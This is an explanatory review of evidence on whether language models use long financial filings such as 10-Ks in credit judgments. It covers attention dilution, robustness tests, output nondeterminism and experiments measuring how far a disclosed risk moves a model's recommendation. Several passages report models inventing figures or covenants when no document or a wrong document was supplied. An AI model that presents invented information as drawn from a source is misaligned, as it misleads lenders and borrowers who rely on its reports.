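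On this account, a few sentences that closely resemble the relevant one do more harm than a hundred pages of unrelated text. Suppose the relevant sentence has a weight (E) of 100, and 10,000 unrelated tokens have a weight of 0.001 each. The unrelated tokens add up to 10, so the sentence keeps 91% of the attention. Four similar sentences with a weight of 75 each would add another 300 and reduce that share to 24%.

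In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested that prediction on five small open models. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. With random words or numbers as filler, one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, remained at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When sentences of the same form filled the same space, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The drop came mostly from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. Sentences that gave codes for other things made little difference in the shorter inputs, where Liu could measure their effect separately.

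Across 126,473 trials, the share of attention on the correct sentence explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in performance, depending on the model, while length explained at most 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B performed well until the share fell to about 35%, then deteriorated quickly. Liu measured attention without altering it, so the strong correlation does not prove that lost attention caused the errors.

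Liu also disputes the masking experiment, because masking leaves a gap of thousands of positions between the facts and the question, and models never encounter such a gap in training. On the river task at 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, whereas leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. If masking itself reduces accuracy, the experiment cannot measure how much length reduces it.

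This objection is convincing when a model only has to find a fact, but less so when it has to reason with one. Liu's own test on multiple-choice problems used visible neutral filler only up to about 4,000 tokens, where accuracy fell from 59.1% to 57.5%. Blank spaces of the same length reduced it to 36.0%, so they are a poor substitute for neutral text. Du and colleagues used visible essays about other subjects, and Llama still lost accuracy at 30,000 tokens. Length may therefore hurt reasoning in small models even if it barely affects their ability to find a sentence.

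In real documents, competition also tends to grow with length, because more passages make it more likely that one closely resembles the right one. Liu cites theoretical work in which the relevant passage's lead in score must grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of distractors. Going from 1,000 distractors to 100,000 would require a lead about 29% larger.

A 10-K contains many figures that a model could mistake for the one it was asked to find. Calder's total debt appears for this year and last year, and sometimes for a subsidiary, with nearly the same words around each figure. An amended credit agreement may contain two different debt limits. A bank that tests its tool by padding a short extract with unrelated text would miss this problem. A better test would pad Calder's 10-K with Calder's own earlier filings.

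### Context windows and effective context length

A model's effective context length is the input length up to which it performs a given task acceptably. It depends on the task and on what the bank counts as acceptable, so a model can have several. The most useful distinction between tasks is whether the model must find one passage, such as Calder's settlement, or combine many, such as when adding up obligations from a dozen notes.

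The best current models are very good at finding a particular passage in a long text. In the MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the response to one of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, it scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The weakness of Liu's small models with lookalikes has therefore largely disappeared on this test, at least when there are eight. OpenAI reports the best score across all levels of reasoning effort, so a bank that uses a lower-effort setting may get less accurate results. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a context window of a million tokens and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced the model.

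Long inputs are harder for models when the answer depends on combining many pieces of information. GraphWalks gives a model a long list of links between points and asks, for example, which points lie a certain number of steps from a starting point. Missing one link can make the answer wrong. In Anthropic's own tests from June 2026, as summarised by Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On an easier version that asks only which points link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

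If a bank required a score of at least 90, the effective lengths would be as follows.

| Model | Context window | Task | Longest tested input with a score of 90 or more | Score on the longest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,000,000 tokens | Finding one of eight similar passages | 512,000 to 1,000,000 tokens | 96.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,000,000 tokens | Following links | 256,000 tokens | 79.4 |
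| GPT-4o (2024) | 128,000 tokens | Finding all headlines about a company | About 32,000 tokens | 40 |

A typical 10-K is about 117,000 tokens long. It fits into all three context windows but is more than three times GPT-4o's effective length for headlines. The two 2026 models handle much longer inputs in these tests. A loan file with five years of 10-Ks would be well over half a million tokens, long enough for the drop in performance on combining tasks to matter.

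Older and cheaper models vary much more. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. It averaged the scores for each ability over all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, then over all lengths up to a million. GPT-5.2's average for finding passages fell from 88.2 to 47.3, while its average for learning a task from examples in the input stayed near 98. Overall scores fell by 24.3% on average, and the drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without its reasoning mode.

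Part of that fall occurred because Huang and colleagues cut text from the middle of inputs that were longer than a model's window, so some models never received the full text. This fairly reflects what a user would experience, but it is a different fault from failing to use text the model did receive. A bank can avoid this truncation by checking that the file fits in the model's window.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found no measurable loss in GPT-4.1's performance up to 32,000 tokens and a decline on longer inputs. A validator who tested only up to 32,000 tokens would have missed the decline. The experiment used only 100 questions. The paper's proposed remedy is to filter out most passages before the model reads them, but its benefit was not statistically clear even at 512,000 tokens.

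Claims about whole tasks need separate evidence. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across "millions of tokens" in long tasks. The model's context window holds one million tokens, so it must do such a task in stages, and Anthropic credits part of the improvement to notes the model writes for itself. The claim is about an agent working with notes and does not show how well the model reads one very long document in a single pass.

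None of these tests closely resembles a credit memo. Each question specifies what to look for, and a lookup or a list of links has one right answer. An analyst who asks for a recommendation on Calder doesn't mention settlements. A model could pass every test in the table and still have a retrieval-integration gap, meaning that it can find a fact but the fact doesn't affect its judgment.

### Changing the wording or damaging the document

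Staff type in a hurry and upload the wrong file. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) introduces FailSafeQA, a test built around such mistakes. It has 220 questions on extracts from 10-Ks, and most of the extracts are between 16,000 and 27,000 tokens long. The researchers work for Writer, which sells one of the 24 models they tested.

The experiment changed each question in three ways. One version had spelling mistakes, another left out words as people do in a search engine, and the third replaced financial terms with everyday language. A fourth change added typical scanning errors to the document. In all four cases, the model being tested should answer as usual. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 6, and 4 or more counted as acceptable.

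| Version | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question and clean document | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Misspelled question | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| Incomplete question | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Question in everyday language | 92% | 89% | 95% |
| Scanning errors in the document | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Acceptable in all five versions | 85% | 81% | 90% |

Changes in spelling hardly mattered, while everyday language and scanning errors did more harm. The last row is the strictest and most informative measure because it counts only the questions answered acceptably in every version. The model o1 gave acceptable answers to at least 89% of the questions in each version, but it failed on different questions in different versions, so only 81% were answered acceptably in all of them.

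In two further tests, Kamble and colleagues supplied either no document or an irrelevant one, so the model should have declined to answer. OpenAI's o3-mini, the most robust model in the table, invented information in 41% of these cases. Writer's own model, Palmyra-Fin-128k-Instruct, had the best result, declining properly in 80% of them, but for 17% of the questions it failed to answer at least one of the five ordinary versions acceptably. The models that handled bad wording best tended to be the ones that answered when they should have declined.

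Kamble and colleagues measure this trade-off by combining the robustness score R with the declining score G in the formula (1 + β²)RG / (β²G + R). A bank chooses β according to how much it values answering over declining. With β at 1, which weights the two equally, o3-mini scores 0.71 and Palmyra-Fin 0.81. Palmyra-Fin stays ahead until β reaches about 2.2. A lender that would rather have no figure than an invented one should set β below 1, which increases Palmyra-Fin's lead.

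Nearly all the models did worse with a missing document than with a wrong one. They were also more likely to invent details when asked to write something, such as a blog post, than when asked a question. Drafting Calder's memo is a writing task, so if the credit agreement silently failed to upload, the memo might well contain a plausible covenant that no one agreed to.

Some of the changes in FailSafeQA altered more than one thing. FailSafeQA treats a question about the main reason for a revenue increase as equivalent to "Why did the company make more money in 2017?", but an accountant could reasonably take the second to be about profit. Scanning errors also break words into more tokens, which made the documents about 1.3 times as long, so length may account for some of the loss in that row.

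The models in FailSafeQA date from early 2025 or before, but systems still in use also have difficulty declining to answer. In *VerifiQuant*, Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026) wrote financial questions that have no single valid numerical answer, for example because a required input is missing, and used them to test systems based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A system whose instructions listed all the necessary checks still gave a plain number for 27.5% of these questions. It named the right problem 65.4% of the time but responded to it properly only 55.8%.

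Ko and colleagues reduced the rate of unjustified numbers to 10.4% by running the checks as separate steps against a library of approved formulas. But the system then answered only 84.0% of 250 ordinary questions, even though the library had been built to contain the formulas those questions needed.

To estimate its own error rate from these percentages, a bank has to count its failed uploads and poor scans and weight each percentage by how often that accident happens. If one upload in 500 fails, a tool that invents an answer after every failure would produce a false memo for 0.2% of files.

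### Running the same request again

A language model often gives different answers to the same request, which complicates any comparison between a short and a long input or between two wordings. If identical requests produce different answers one time in ten, a bank that runs each version once will sometimes see a difference that length or wording did not cause. It has to run each version several times and compare the results as groups.

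Some variation between runs is deliberate. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and at a temperature above zero it sometimes picks one that is not the most probable. At zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same output. In practice the output still varies because of the way computers round numbers.

Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, adding each 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of such additions, and their order can change.

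The order changes because servers process several customers' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, and it affects how the software divides up the additions. The resulting differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. Calder's memo could therefore come out differently when the service is busy than when it is quiet.

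*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) describes an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a large model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and received 80 different texts. The company identified changing batch sizes as the main cause and wrote software that gives the same result for any batch size. Such variation is therefore avoidable, but a bank that rents a model usually cannot choose the software on the vendor's servers.

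The software around a model can also cause variation. If two passages tie in a search, the software may pass them to the model in a different order each time. Vendors' mistakes can cause variation too. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a fault in its software had produced odd outputs at certain batch sizes.

Khatchadourian and Franco, of IBM, measured the variation on three financial tasks: answering questions about the 10-Ks of three large banks, summarising information for clients in a fixed format, and writing database queries. They ran five models 16 times under each set of conditions, for 480 runs in all. They fixed the order of the search results to isolate the variation that came from the models.

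At a temperature of zero, Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's own Granite-3-8B produced identical text every time. On the questions about 10-Ks, Llama-3.3-70B did so in 75% of runs, Mistral Medium in 56%, and GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, in 12.5% (two of 16). At a temperature of 0.2, database queries remained stable, while between 25% and 75% of the answers about 10-Ks were identical. A query's rigid format leaves much less room for variation than a prose answer does.

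Khatchadourian and Franco go too far in concluding that small models suit all regulated tasks and in classifying the largest as non-compliant. They counted two outputs as identical only if every character matched, so a moved comma was enough to fail. None of the American, British or Canadian guidance on model risk requires two runs to match word for word. For a credit memo, only the figures and the recommendation need to stay the same. The five models differ in developer and design as well as size, so the experiment cannot show that size caused the differences in their results.

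Sixteen identical runs are weak evidence for the "100%" stability figure, because a model that differs in as many as one run in six could still produce them. The main comparison of providers tests Qwen on a local machine against Granite on IBM's cloud, so it does not show what would happen if a bank moved the same model between hosts.

More runs would narrow the uncertainty, but Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that a bank using a vendor's service cannot verify that its runs are independent. If the bank sends 100 requests within a minute, they may be processed under similar traffic, and their outputs may agree more than those from requests spread over a month. Spreading requests across different days and times of day would be a fairer test.

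Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that an answer is right. In one comparison, Ko and colleagues asked a model each of the 250 ordinary questions five times. It gave the same answer all five times on 210 of them, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. Repeating the question would not have exposed those errors. It also would not expose the error in a memo that recommends renewing Calder's loan every time because the model gives the settlement no weight.

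## Experiments on whether a model uses what it finds

If a model describes Calder's settlement correctly but makes the same recommendation with or without it, the model has a retrieval-integration gap. Liu and Liu, of Boston College and Columbia Business School, measured this gap in *Reading Is Not Using* and found that it appears as documents get longer.

### Isolating one disclosure

Liu and Liu kept the information about each company fixed and lengthened the document only with unrelated text. Comparing a model's judgment of a short excerpt with its judgment of the full 10-K would also have changed the information about the company. The full 10-K might show a large cash balance, for example, and a sensible analyst might worry less about the settlement after reading it.

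They started from the annual reports of twelve American companies. For each one, they invented a specific risk, such as a covenant with little headroom, a legal settlement or a cap on an indemnity, and wrote one paragraph disclosing it with amounts. They discarded any invented fact that would have required changes elsewhere in the filing. Then they condensed each company's material into a very short filing and added accounting and legal prose until the input reached 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. The longest inputs were about as long as a typical 10-K.

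At each length, the model judged six versions of the document and had to answer "buy", "hold" or "sell" for each. One version contained the risk paragraph, and the other five had neutral text of equal length in its place. Next-word probabilities are available for open models, so Liu and Liu could read the exact probability of "sell" without sampling many answers.

They call their measure marginal decision influence. If D(T) is the judgment with the risk paragraph present and D(N₁) to D(N₅) are the judgments on the neutral versions, then:

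Marginal decision influence = D(T) − [D(N₁) + D(N₂) + D(N₃) + D(N₄) + D(N₅)] / 5

Suppose a model gives "sell" a probability of 41.0% when Calder's filing includes the settlement, and 37.2%, 37.6%, 37.7%, 38.1% and 38.4% on the five neutral versions. The neutral average is 37.8%, so the influence of the settlement is 3.2 percentage points. With only one of the neutral versions, the result would have been between 2.6 and 3.8 points, depending on which text replaced the settlement.

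Inserting even an irrelevant paragraph slightly shifts a model's output. Liu and Liu therefore inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company in the same way and used the resulting shifts as a noise level. They counted a disclosure as having an effect only if its influence stood out from that noise.

A separate request tested retrieval by asking the model what the filing disclosed about the matter, and the answer was scored against a fixed list of amounts and facts. Because the request was separate, it could not draw the model's attention to the disclosure before the model made its judgment.

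### The effect of a longer filing

The main model was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a mid-sized open model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from Alibaba. The table shows how many percentage points the disclosure added to each model's judgment when the unrelated text came before the company's filing.

| Model | Judgment | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
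| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Probability of "sell" | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Probability of "sell" | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probability of "sell" | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Probability of "sell" | 4.7 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| qwen3.8-max | Stated probability of default | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

For the main model, the effect at 32,000 tokens and beyond was no larger than the effect of an irrelevant paragraph. At 8,000 tokens, it was distinguishable from noise only when the unrelated text came after the filing. Yet the model retrieved the facts correctly for all twelve companies at every length and never claimed to find them in the neutral versions, so a validator who only asked it questions would have found no errors.

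The result also held when Liu and Liu asked the same model whether a credit-rating downgrade was likely, instead of the buy-or-sell question. With the unrelated text after the filing, the disclosure's effect fell from 4.9 points at 2,000 tokens to 0.6 at 128,000.

Llama and Gemma, which come from other developers, showed a similar decline. Gemma still retrieved the disclosure from all ten filings tested at the longest length. But both models reported risk disclosures in 5% to 25% of the neutral filings, so their retrieval scores are less reliable. The negative values in the table mean that the bad news moved a model slightly away from selling, but Liu and Liu tested about forty combinations and would expect a couple of such results by chance.

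#### Seven degrees of severity

Liu and Liu also wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from nearly harmless to near default. At 2,000 tokens, the main model's average probability of "sell" was 23 percentage points higher for the worst version than for the mildest. At 128,000 tokens, the difference was only 4 points.

The model kept more of its ability to rank the versions. Given two versions of the same disclosure, it gave a higher probability of "sell" to the worse one 93% of the time in short documents and 79% of the time in long ones, where guessing would give 50%. In a long loan file, such a model might still rate a breached covenant as worse than one that was narrowly met, but the breach would hardly change its recommendation.

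#### The commercial model

The evidence is weaker for qwen3.8-max, Alibaba's commercial model. Its service does not provide word probabilities, so Liu and Liu asked it for the percentage chance that the company would default within twelve months. At 128,000 tokens, the disclosure still raised its answer by 3.1 percentage points, which differs from zero but not clearly from the noise level.

The decline from the shortest to the longest documents averaged 2.5 points across both placements of the text, which could easily be chance (p = 0.20). The model also kept 88% of its range on the severity test. On this evidence, it may have a gap, but a much smaller one than the main model's.

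The content of the added text seems to affect this model more than length alone. When the added text consisted of other companies' risk disclosures, the effect at 2,000 tokens was 3.7 points, compared with 5.5 for unrelated text. At 8,000 tokens of disclosures, the effect was −4.3 points. This is a reason not to put several borrowers' filings into one request.

### Disclosures from actual filings

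Investors and lenders read disclosures written by companies, not by researchers, so Liu and Liu ran an exploratory test on the 10-Ks of twenty other companies, all filed after the models' training had ended. They replaced a disclosure in each filing with neutral text and compared the model's judgment before and after. In both versions, they deleted any other passages that repeated the disclosure's distinctive amounts.

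In an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens, the disclosure raised the 27-billion-parameter model's probability of "sell" by an average of 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 7.9. For the sixteen disclosures that were clearly bad news, the average was 4.2 points and the interval excluded zero. In the complete filing, the model retrieved all twenty disclosures correctly, but the effect was 0.0 points, give or take 0.3.

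This result depends on a single model. The smaller main model did not respond to the real disclosures even in excerpts, and it passed the retrieval test on only 13 of 19 full filings. A full filing also has more information about the same company than an excerpt does, a problem the main experiment avoids. In the main experiment, the larger model still moved by 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens. Some of its fall to zero on real filings may therefore be a reasonable response to the extra information.

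### How the disclosure reaches the judgment

The Qwen3.5 models carry information forward in two ways. They use attention to look back at the source text, and they keep a running summary of fixed size, which they update with every token. As the document grows, each fact gets less room in the summary.

Liu and Liu examined the numbers inside the main model to see where the disclosure got lost. The model's internal representation of the risk at the disclosure itself was about as clear in a 128,000-token document as in a 2,000-token one. They could not detect anything specific to the disclosure at the point where the model gives its recommendation in documents of any length, including short ones, where the disclosure clearly affected the answer. They infer that the information stays where the model read it and that attention, the running summary or both carry its effect to the answer.

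The test of the running summary used two documents that were identical except for the disclosure. The researchers stopped both runs just after the paragraph where the documents differed, exchanged the running summaries and let the model read the rest. When the document contained the disclosure but the summary came from the neutral run, about 65% of the disclosure's effect disappeared. When the document was neutral but the summary came from the run with the disclosure, 44% of the effect appeared, although the disclosure was not in the text the model could look back at. Exchanging summaries between two neutral documents also changed the output, but not in any consistent direction.

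Blocking the model's attention to the disclosure removed 44% to 48% of the effect, while blocking attention to the neutral paragraph in the same place made no difference. Blocking only the few attention heads that focused most on the disclosure had no clear effect, so other heads can apparently take over. The shares for the two routes add up to more than 100% because each route affects the other as the model processes the text.

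These experiments show how a disclosure affects the judgment in inputs of 2,000 tokens. The explanation for the failure at 128,000 tokens is less certain. Attention to the disclosure does shrink, with one head giving it 1.5% of its attention in the short documents and 0.06% in the long ones. But when Liu and Liu copied the output of such heads from a short run into a long one, output from a neutral document shifted the judgment almost as much as output from a document with the disclosure. The intervention therefore did not clearly restore the lost information.

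A further test supports the idea that the running summary becomes overcrowded. In inputs of 8,000 tokens, moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question made no measurable difference. When the distance stayed at 1,000 tokens and the input grew from 8,000 to 32,000, the disclosure's effect fell by 0.8 points. At 128,000 tokens, the disclosure had no detectable effect even when it was right next to the question. If a bank's model behaves this way, moving the litigation note to the end of Calder's file will not help.

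### Procedures that might restore the effect

Liu and Liu then changed the steps the main model followed before giving a recommendation. The table shows the disclosure's effect in percentage points, again with the unrelated text first.

| Procedure | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the filing and decide | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Read the filing, then a word-for-word copy of the disclosure, and decide | 0.2 | 1.3 |
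| Summarise the filing section by section and decide from the notes | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Answer a question about the disclosure, then decide with the answer and the filing in view | 12.6 | 8.5 |

Only the last procedure worked well. At 128,000 tokens, the disclosure moved the judgment in the expected direction for all twelve companies. The effect was smaller, at 5.5 points, when the unrelated text came after the filing.

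Summarising failed because the model's notes usually left out the disclosure. It was missing from all 24 sets of notes on the shortest documents, even though each document fitted into a single section, and from 21 of 24 sets on the longest. The model had a strict length limit for its notes and filled them with revenue, expenses and cash, often running out of space in mid-sentence. A bank might get a better result by allowing longer notes or telling the model to record every covenant and settlement, but Liu and Liu tested only this design.

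A restatement that the researchers wrote from the answer key worked as well as the model's own, so the model does not have to write it. One from a less capable model worked less well, probably because it was less accurate. The successful restatements were short, structured answers to a specific question. A copy of the original paragraph in the same place helped little. The versions differed in several ways at once, so the experiment does not show which feature mattered.

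The word-for-word copy failed when Liu and Liu kept the whole filing in the model's context. This does not contradict the recitation remedy of Du and colleagues, in which the model answered from the copy alone.

**Longer reasoning.** Many commercial models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Turning this on for qwen3.8-max reduced the disclosure's effect in short documents from 6.1 points to about 2. At 128,000 tokens, the effect was 3.1 points without reasoning, 2.2 with a little reasoning and 0.2 at the highest setting tested. These results come from one vendor's model. Yu, Qi and colleagues found in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* that enough guided reasoning fixes some failures to find information in long texts. Reasoning may help a model find a fact without making it give the fact more weight.

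The restatement also worked when Liu and Liu inserted risk paragraphs they had written into the twelve companies' complete 10-Ks. Direct reading produced an effect of −0.4 points, and the restatement raised it to 4.3. They did not try the restatement on the twenty disclosures that companies had written themselves.

The restatement, like recitation, works only if someone knows what to ask about. A bank can ask about settlements and covenants in every file, but it can't ask about a risk that nobody has thought of. Finding such risks is one reason to read a 10-K.

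### How far the result applies to current models

The sample of twelve companies is small, and the size of the main model's effect is uncertain (3.2 points, 95% interval 1.4 to 5.1). The decline with length is still well supported for that model (p = 0.004 with both placements combined).

The loss of influence can also look larger than it is when the probability of "sell" falls. An influence that raises a probability from 40% to 43.2% would raise one of 5% to only about 5.7%. The unrelated text made the models somewhat more optimistic, which would lower the probability of "sell", and subtracting the neutral versions does not correct for this effect. The lower probability cannot fully explain the loss, because the restatement still moved the main model by 8.5 points in the longest documents.

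The choice of main model is a bigger limitation. Liu and Liu chose a base model because the tools for examining its internal state exist only for base models. A bank would use the assistant version, which gave strange results. At 8,000 tokens and beyond, with the unrelated text before the filing, the bad news made the assistant version 3 to 5 points less likely to recommend selling. With the text after the filing, the bad news made it slightly more likely to do so at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this. A bank would find a recommendation that depends on the file's layout at least as worrying as one that the disclosure doesn't affect.

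They tested three commercial models:

- **qwen3.8-max** provided the default-probability and reasoning results.
- **A dated version of qwen3.5-plus** retrieved the facts equally well at every length, but its default probabilities were too erratic to measure the disclosure's effect.
- **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite**, a low-cost Google model, ran at its lowest reasoning setting. The disclosure raised its share of "sell" recommendations by 16.5 points at 2,000 tokens and 2.9 at 128,000. Its retrieval also fell, from twelve companies to seven, so part of its problem was an ordinary failure to find the facts.

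None of these is a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Larger models in the experiment did better. The 27-billion-parameter model responded about as strongly at 128,000 tokens as the main model did at 2,000, but it still lost about two-thirds of the effect it showed on short documents. A stronger model might have no measurable loss at the length of a 10-K, or might show the same loss only on a file several times as long.

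Liu and Liu describe the August 2026 paper as a very preliminary draft. No independent replication, published critique or rerun on the leading models of late 2026 appears to exist. The closest evidence on newer models comes from experiments on other tasks.

### Related experiments outside finance

The closest parallel is a study of software agents. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) asked models to choose an agent's next action and separately asked them factual questions about the same situation. It tested 17 fast systems, most of them built to pick from fixed options, and the reasoning model GPT-6.1. The six most accurate fast systems and GPT-6.1 made most of their wrong choices in situations where they had answered every factual question correctly. GPT-6.1 had the highest share of such errors, at 85%.

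That share is less alarming than it sounds. GPT-6.1 got all the facts right in 94% of the situations, so most of its errors would occur in those situations even if misreading had no effect on its choices. It chose wrongly in 10.5% of those situations and in 29.9% of the ones where it had misread something. Many of the supposed errors were also harmless, because the chosen action was as good as the reference answer.

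Li and colleagues also built a cleaner test, in which the facts fully determined the right choice. Each of its 1,200 situations had four rules to apply in order and a default action. The fast model Jev answered nearly all the factual questions correctly and chose perfectly when given only a list of the facts, but it chose correctly only 79.1% of the time when given the full record of events. Adding Jev's own factual answers to the record raised this to 96.8%, much as the restatement helped in the financial experiment. Adding irrelevant facts lowered it to 75.1%.

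GPT-6.1 was right 92.8% of the time on the same test. Only 26 of its 86 errors came after it had read all four relevant facts correctly, so misreading was its main problem. Adding its own answers barely helped. This suggests that a strong reasoning model can use the facts it has read when explicit rules specify which facts matter. A lending recommendation has no such rules, and the experiment did not use documents as long as a 10-K.

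The remedy also helped much less in ordinary situations, where Jev's own answers added 2.1 points to its accuracy. The factual questions there did not cover everything the decision required. A bank that asks its tool about settlements but not about the definition of EBITDA could have the same problem.

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by giving them an old treatment recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of 1,709 changes but fully applied only 77.9%, although 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct. Some gap is inevitable because fully applying a change is harder than noticing it.

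The omissions still mattered. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and judged 144 of them incomplete, including 61 that were clinically wrong. When Zeng and colleagues told the small model Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority, it repeated outdated advice less often, but the share of changes it carried through fully rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. An instruction to "take all material risks into account" may likewise do little to make a credit memo more complete.

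What a model reports when asked directly can similarly differ from what it writes in an ordinary answer. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems the same papers and asked whether certain research questions were still open. In separate judgments, the systems classified 92% of the questions as unstudied, but they said so plainly in only 52% of their ordinary answers and hedged in almost all the rest. A credit officer could have the same problem if a tool identifies a likely breach when asked but writes in the memo that headroom is "somewhat limited".

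Search-based systems can also fail to use the evidence they find. *MemTrace* (2026) tested how systems answer questions from long-term records of earlier conversations. In one analysis of 300 questions, the search found the relevant evidence for 279, but the system still failed on 220 of those. When the model received the correct evidence directly, it answered 80% to 85% of the questions correctly. So how a system selects and presents evidence can matter as much as whether the search finds it.

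*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. In its experiments, models did better with a set of articles guaranteed to include the evidence than with passages that software had selected from 609 articles. The comparison was unequal because the first condition removed the difficulty of finding the right articles. The test of leading models also used only 50 questions. The two positions are compatible, because tests of factual answers cannot measure whether a fact a model finds affects its judgment.

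### How large the response should be

Marginal decision influence measures how far a disclosure moves a judgment. It cannot show whether that change is the right size, because nobody knows how much a given settlement should raise the probability of "sell". In the short documents, a disclosure moved the main model's judgment by 3.2 points when the model read the filing directly and by 12.6 points when it first answered a question about the disclosure. The information was the same in both cases, so at least one of these changes was the wrong size. The 8.5 points in the long documents show that the restatement restored an effect, but the model may have overreacted.

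A model is sometimes right not to change its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses a related measure, based on whether the model's answer changes when one piece of information is removed. By that measure, information has no influence if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. If Calder's sales had collapsed and the memo already recommended refusing the loan, removing the settlement might not change the recommendation, even if the model had considered the settlement properly.

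Models can also give a passage too much weight. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) examined 48 written chains of reasoning from models that had seen a passage of limited relevance before making a decision. All 48 used the passage to support the recommended action, including 25 in which the model had acknowledged that the evidence was weak or might not apply. The 48 were not a random sample, so the counts do not measure how often this happens. They do show that when a model's memo warns that evidence is weak, the model may not have discounted it.

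The weight a model gives to evidence can also depend on its assigned role. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,575 company filings and found that different investor roles led to different conclusions, mostly because the models interpreted the same evidence differently. A tool told to act as a cautious lender might therefore give more weight to Calder's settlement than one told to act as a relationship manager, even if both described it accurately.

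For some questions, the bank knows how the settlement should change the model's answer. If the bank asks whether Calder will still comply with its covenant next year, the answer must change from yes to no. For the loan recommendation, the bank can check only weaker requirements, for example, that a larger settlement never makes the model more likely to recommend renewing the loan.

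## What surveys, examinations and incidents show about systems in use

Experiments can show that a model fails to use a settlement disclosed in a long filing, but they can't show how many lenders use such a model or how often their staff miss its mistakes. Evidence on those questions comes from surveys, accounts of what examiners ask, and errors that become public. It is much weaker than the experimental evidence because most of it is what firms choose to report about themselves.

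### How widely firms use language models

The newest large survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, and generative AI makes up 56% of the systems they reported. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models (large general-purpose models, most of which process language) made up 17% of reported uses. The two categories are not identical, and the regulators caution that the respondents and the scope of the survey have changed. Still, differing definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

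The 86% includes firms that use AI but not language models. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) gives the survey's scope as the "development, deployment, and use of artificial intelligence and machine learning", so a firm whose only AI is a ten-year-old fraud detection system counts as a user. The survey was also voluntary, and firms with an AI programme to describe were probably more willing to complete it.

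A few large firms dominate the figures on systems. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, while almost half of all firms reported ten or fewer. If 90% of the systems at those ten firms and about 30% at the other 186 were generative, the overall generative share would still be 56%.

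Two other surveys from 2026 asked different people about different things.

| Survey | Who answered | What counts as use | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, July 2026 | 196 British firms | Any AI or machine learning in use | 86% of firms |
| CCAF, published April 2026 | Financial firms around the world | Deploying AI "at some level" | Four in five firms |
| Smarsh, published April 2026 | 2,000 people working in British finance and insurance | Respondents' own use of generative AI | 61% use it every day |

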